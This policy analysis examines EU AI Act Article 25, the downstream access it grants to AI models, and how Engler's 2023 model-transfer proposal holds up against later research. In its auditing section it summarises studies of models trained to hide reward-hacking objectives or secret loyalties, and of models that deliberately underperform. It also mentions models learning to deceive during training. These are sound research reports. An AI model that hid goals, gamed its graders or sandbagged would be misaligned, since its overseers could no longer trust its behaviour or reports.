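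The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, published by the Commission, marks the changes in the consolidated text. Under paragraph 2, the help that the original provider must give now includes, where relevant, enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess whether the system complies, a description of known limitations and ways the system fails, and "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". Paragraph 4 already covered suppliers of AI systems, tools and components, and now also names AI models. This removes a possible argument that a company selling only a model did not need a written agreement.

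The amended article does not define "targeted", but the word suggests access for a particular purpose, such as a larger testing allowance or a more detailed view of the model's outputs, rather than a permanent copy. A downstream developer might argue that some test requires a copy of the model, but the supplier could point to paragraph 5, which protects trade secrets and intellectual property when paragraph 2 applies. This is closer to the compromise Engler suggested in February 2023, that suppliers might keep their models but give customers better ways to test them.

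Suppliers of finished systems can also avoid the cooperation duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn their system into a high-risk one. This opt-out was already in the 2024 Act, where it referred to the duty to hand over documentation, and the amended wording adds the duty to cooperate. Unlike the exemption in the Council's 2022 text, it does not require good faith, and it still applies when the supplier has reason to expect misuse. It is therefore close to the disclaimer that Kak and her colleagues had warned about.

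The opt-out applies only to paragraph 2, and paragraph 4 has no equivalent. A company that supplies a model for a hiring tool therefore cannot use the opt-out to avoid the written agreement, though it can still refuse to sell for that purpose. Engler's proposal gives suppliers a similar choice between meeting the conditions for high-risk use and staying out of those markets, but the condition in paragraph 4 is an agreement on access and assistance.

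Authorities will be able to fine companies that break these rules, because the amendments added the obligations in Article 25(2) and (4) to the list of finable breaches in Article 99(4). The original list left out Article 25, although member states could set their own penalties for any infringement. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and now somewhat larger "small mid-cap" firms, the maximum is the lower of the two.

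The duties in Article 25 will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. In the meantime, downstream developers can rely on the documentation duties in Article 53, but not on a right to technical access under Article 25.

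The amendments also divide supervision, whereas Engler's plan would have regulators deal with one company. Under the agreed text, published by the Council of the EU, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises a system if the same corporate group made both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. If a separate company built the system, national authorities usually supervise that company while the Commission supervises the model's developer. An investigation into a biased hiring tool could therefore involve two companies and two sets of regulators.

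A rule on bias testing may still give some firms a reason to want their own copy of a model. Under the new Article 4a, which largely carries over a provision from the 2024 Act, the provider of a high-risk system may exceptionally use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. A firm that runs the model on its own computers can meet this condition fairly easily. A firm using an API could keep applicants' ethnicity in a separate file and send only their CVs, but a CV may reveal a disability or religion. The article does not specify whether an API supplier that processes the data on the firm's behalf counts as another party.

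## How the argument's premises have held up, 2023 to 2026

EU law will entitle downstream developers to some technical access to a supplier's model, but Engler wanted them to have the model itself. How much they lose without it depends on questions such as what a tester can learn from queries alone and what those queries cost. These questions were hard to answer in 2022, but researchers have since studied several of them.

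### What a tester gains by holding the model

Engler thought a developer with the model object could examine it in ways an API prevents. Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the best-known case for this view in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Queries reveal only the failures the test cases happen to trigger, but an auditor with white-box access can search for failures more systematically. However, Casper and colleagues were writing about outside auditors, and thought technical, physical and legal safeguards could keep the security risks of white-box access small. A supplier could offer its customers similar access without giving them a copy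 of the model.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, tested for bias in simulated decisions, including credit scoring and criminal trials. Their black-box test for credit scoring changed the stated gender in 1,000 loan applicants' profiles and compared the model's predictions. For the white-box test, they left gender out of the profiles and found the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to it. For each applicant, they removed the activations' component along that direction, then shifted the activations along it in steps from masculine to feminine. They used the slope of a line fitted to the resulting predictions to measure how strongly the model relied on gender. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the black-box test found a gap of less than one percentage point between men and women, while the white-box test found a gap of about five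 points, with men rated as worse credit risks.

The trial results are harder to interpret. The models had to convict or acquit defendants based only on a transcript of their speech, in either African American or mainstream white English. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, the black-box test showed a racial gap in convictions of about 3 points, while the white-box test showed a gap of nearly 20. The white-box gap fell below 5 points when the researchers derived the direction for race from a different set of texts. The black-box results were even less stable. Llama convicted white defendants about 1 point more often when only dialect indicated race, and 14 points more often when the prompt stated it. The white-box test showed a gap of about 3 points against Black defendants, so the two methods gave opposite results about which group the model disadvantaged.

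Changing a model's activations also does not directly show what would happen to real applicants. Cyberey and colleagues found that black-box estimates of bias moved closer to their white-box estimates when the inputs contained strong indirect cues about gender. A tester with better queries could therefore have found some of the bias without seeing inside the model.

Other researchers have looked for behaviour that a model conceals. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated it without knowing what was wrong. The three teams with the weights and the training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which had only an API, did not. This seems to give Engler's proposal limited support, because his rule would give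 customers documentation about the training data rather than the data itself, and the experiment could not separate the value of the data from the value of the weights.

A larger comparison, which Marks co-wrote, was less favourable to white-box access. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to disclose it. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and succeeded if one of its ten final guesses named the behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second model write many fragments of text for the target model to continue outside the usual chat format.

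Tools that read or altered the model's internals did less well. They helped most on one of the easier groups of models, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models that hid their behaviour best, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. The best methods therefore required an API that lets testers do more than chat, which suppliers could provide without handing over the model.

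The study is a limited guide to what a downstream developer needs. The researchers planted each behaviour through narrow training, which may make it easier to find than a fault that develops on its own. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. A company building a hiring tool is also more likely to be looking for ordinary bias than a secret loyalty.

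Queries may be enough for simpler models. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a language model with a calculator audited clinical prediction networks from start to finish without the model files. It chose a reference, searched for departures from it, measured them and described them in plain language. Once a person knew what kind of problem to look for, a few lines of code worked as well as the language model. The language model also reported the networks' own noise as faithfully as the faults the researchers had planted, so someone still had to judge which findings mattered. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that it carries fewer risks than stronger forms, but leaves open when an auditor needs more access.

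Engler was right that a firm can test a model better with the model object than through an API alone, because it can run every test the API allows and more. The later studies weaken his further claim that a firm must have the model object to test well enough.

### The price of testing through an API

Engler also argued that suppliers' charges discourage extensive testing. In November 2022, OpenAI charged $0.02 per 1,000 tokens (word fragments) for its largest GPT-3 model. At that price, the maker of a CV-screening tool would have paid $2,000 to run 100,000 CVs through the model, if each CV and its instructions took up about 1,000 tokens. Testing ten versions of each CV, with different names or other details, would have cost $20,000, and the same again after each major change to the product.

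In July 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, a better model than GPT-3, at $0.15 per million input tokens. At that price the same run cost $15, or $150 with ten versions of every CV, plus a little for the model's short answers. Suppliers had cut the price more than a hundredfold, though no law required them to.

This calculation makes API testing look somewhat cheaper than it is. A firm has to test the model its product uses, and the leading models cost far more than the small ones. Many also write out long reasoning before they answer, and the supplier bills for it. A supplier can still cap the number of requests or withdraw the model. But a firm with its own copy must pay for computing too, so Engler exaggerated when he wrote that transfer would let developers "infinitely test" a model. Price was a good reason to worry about API access in 2022, but it is now a fairly weak one for most tests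 of a hiring tool.

### What a small firm can take on

Under Engler's rule, the downstream developer would bear all the legal duties once it had the model and its documentation. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) supports the first half of his reasoning, that somebody has to assess a model in its particular use. Evaluators of a program built only for credit scoring know what it should predict, what inputs it will receive and how to check its answers. A general-purpose model has no such task. Its developer can measure broad abilities with standard tests, but the results are often a poor guide to how the model will perform in a real job. Once a firm turns the model into a CV-screening tool, evaluators again have a specific task to test it on.

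They recommended that regulators look at the whole "risk chain" behind a use rather than hold one company responsible for everything. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), Williams, Schuett and Anderljung went further, expecting that regulators would need to place duties on the original developers, partly because downstream developers are too numerous and varied to regulate easily.

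Suppliers have also become less open about what went into their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large developers on how much they disclose, and the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Developers disclosed especially little about training data. Engler's rule would have required suppliers to provide documentation about that data, and the scores suggest that many would not have provided it voluntarily.

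A firm that wants its own copy of a strong model can now often get one without the rule Engler proposed. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 for anyone to download. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* reports that even sceptics rated it "pretty much on par" with the best public models of early 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still offer their leading models only as a service, so a firm that wants the best model usually has to use an API.

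Running such a large model requires many chips. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2, from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up about 1,000 gigabytes. A common type of data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the firm would need at least 13 just to hold the model. It could rent them by the hour, but continuous use would be expensive. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Sheshadri and colleagues used takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on two such chips. The models in the credit and trial experiments had only seven or eight billion parameters and can run on a single good graphics card.

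Expertise may be a bigger obstacle than hardware. Sheshadri and colleagues found that raw readings from a model's internals were too long and noisy for their agent to use, so they had to build several stages of filtering. Few makers of hiring software could do this themselves, though they could hire an auditor or buy better tools as they appear.

### Safeguards against misuse

Engler claimed that no change to a model could prevent people from misusing it, and wanted governments to rely on online platforms and laws like the Digital Services Act. That approach has worked badly against sexual deepfakes. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament.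 The category is broad. Eight members appeared in manipulated images that were still online, while web pages linked the names of 22 members to tools for making such images.

Shultz and colleagues blamed EU rules that apply only after the harm is done and depend on victims to find and report the images. They also faulted the rules for placing the strongest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the material is on small and often offshore sites. They wanted regulators to intervene earlier.

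An EU ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The agreed text (Council of the EU, *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading*, 2026) forbids companies to market systems intended for this purpose. It also covers other systems if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use them to produce such material "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Examples in a recital include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs, restricting its use and detecting abuse. The measures must match the state of the art and either prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the likelihood that the system will produce it.

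EU lawmakers thus assumed that developers can help reduce misuse, which Engler had doubted, but they did not expect safeguards to stop everyone. Engler gave the example of someone who retrains an image generator on pornographic pictures, and the wording on technical modification seems to relieve the original provider of responsibility in that case. The ban forbids companies and other organisations from using a system to make such images, but the Act does not apply to individuals acting privately, who are subject to criminal and other law. Shultz and colleagues wanted the ban to cover the misuse of openly released models. The ban is too new to have shown results.

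A supplier that transfers its model gives up some of these safeguards, such as detecting abuse. The recital partly reflects this problem, since the corrective measures it treats as reasonable can depend on how a provider has released its system, "such as open-source releases". Training a model to refuse harmful requests carries over to the copy, but whoever holds the copy may be able to remove that training.

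Filtering the training data is harder to undo. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed texts related to biological threats before training language models with about seven billion parameters. The filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities, and they still resisted acquiring the removed knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of such text. This is the best evidence against Engler's claim that no intervention at the level of the model can work, because the protection remains when the model is handed over. However, the result concerns specialised knowledge in fairly small models, which could still use dangerous information included in the prompt. Filtering would probably help less against sexual deepfakes, which require mostly ordinary image-making abilities and pictures that people can supply themselves.

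### Dangers that arise before a high-risk use

Engler's rule would take effect when a company sells a model for a high-risk use, but some dangers arise earlier. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, gives several examples. A model might learn during training to deceive people, and its users would struggle to detect this. A foreign government might steal the methods behind a powerful model. An employee might sabotage a developer's safety systems, or the developer might use a dangerous model internally and never sell it.

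Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the companies that develop the most advanced AI, whatever models they make. The rules might, for example, apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies might have to disclose their riskiest activities, appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or bring in independent auditors before especially risky decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan preferred this to a threshold based on the computing power used in training, because companies have found other ways to make models more capable. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, although it was much smaller than the full o1 model and probably fell below the usual thresholds.

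Ball and Ramakrishnan considered the objection that a company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit, but courts and regulators already know how to look past such arrangements in banking and labour law. They admitted that they had no very good answer to a harder problem, which is that dangerous abilities might spread to models made by smaller companies.

A developer with billions to spend might guard its model well, but under Engler's rule the maker of a hiring tool would hold a copy of the same model with a fraction of the security budget. The toolmaker would also fall far below the $1 billion threshold, so the rules for large developers would not cover it. Suppliers could require customers to meet security standards. Theft matters much less for a model like Kimi K3, which anyone can already download.

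Ball and Ramakrishnan also thought that rules about uses could burden users more than rules for developers would. A Texas bill would have required many companies to write impact assessments whenever an AI system materially affected someone's access to a job or a service. They argued that this might cover an employer who merely advertised a job on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The bill would also have made companies answer technical questions about AI systems that even researchers might struggle to answer. Engler's rule would give companies more of what they need to answer such questions, but they would still have to answer them.

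Wang and colleagues still prefer to regulate uses and their effects. A children's story generator and a program that screens job applicants may run on the same model, but they raise different concerns. Rules for the model therefore tend to rely on measures such as its size or the computing power used to train it, which are easy to measure but of little help in assessing either application. Nor can a regulator learn from a company's research budget whether a hiring tool discriminates against women. Ball and Ramakrishnan would largely accept this, because they limited their proposal to the risks of the most advanced AI and did not consider how to regulate programs built for a specific task, such as processing insurance claims. Wang and colleagues would allow technical thresholds if regulators used them sparingly and weighed the alternatives. But a rule that applies only once a model is in use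 cannot prevent someone from stealing it before then.
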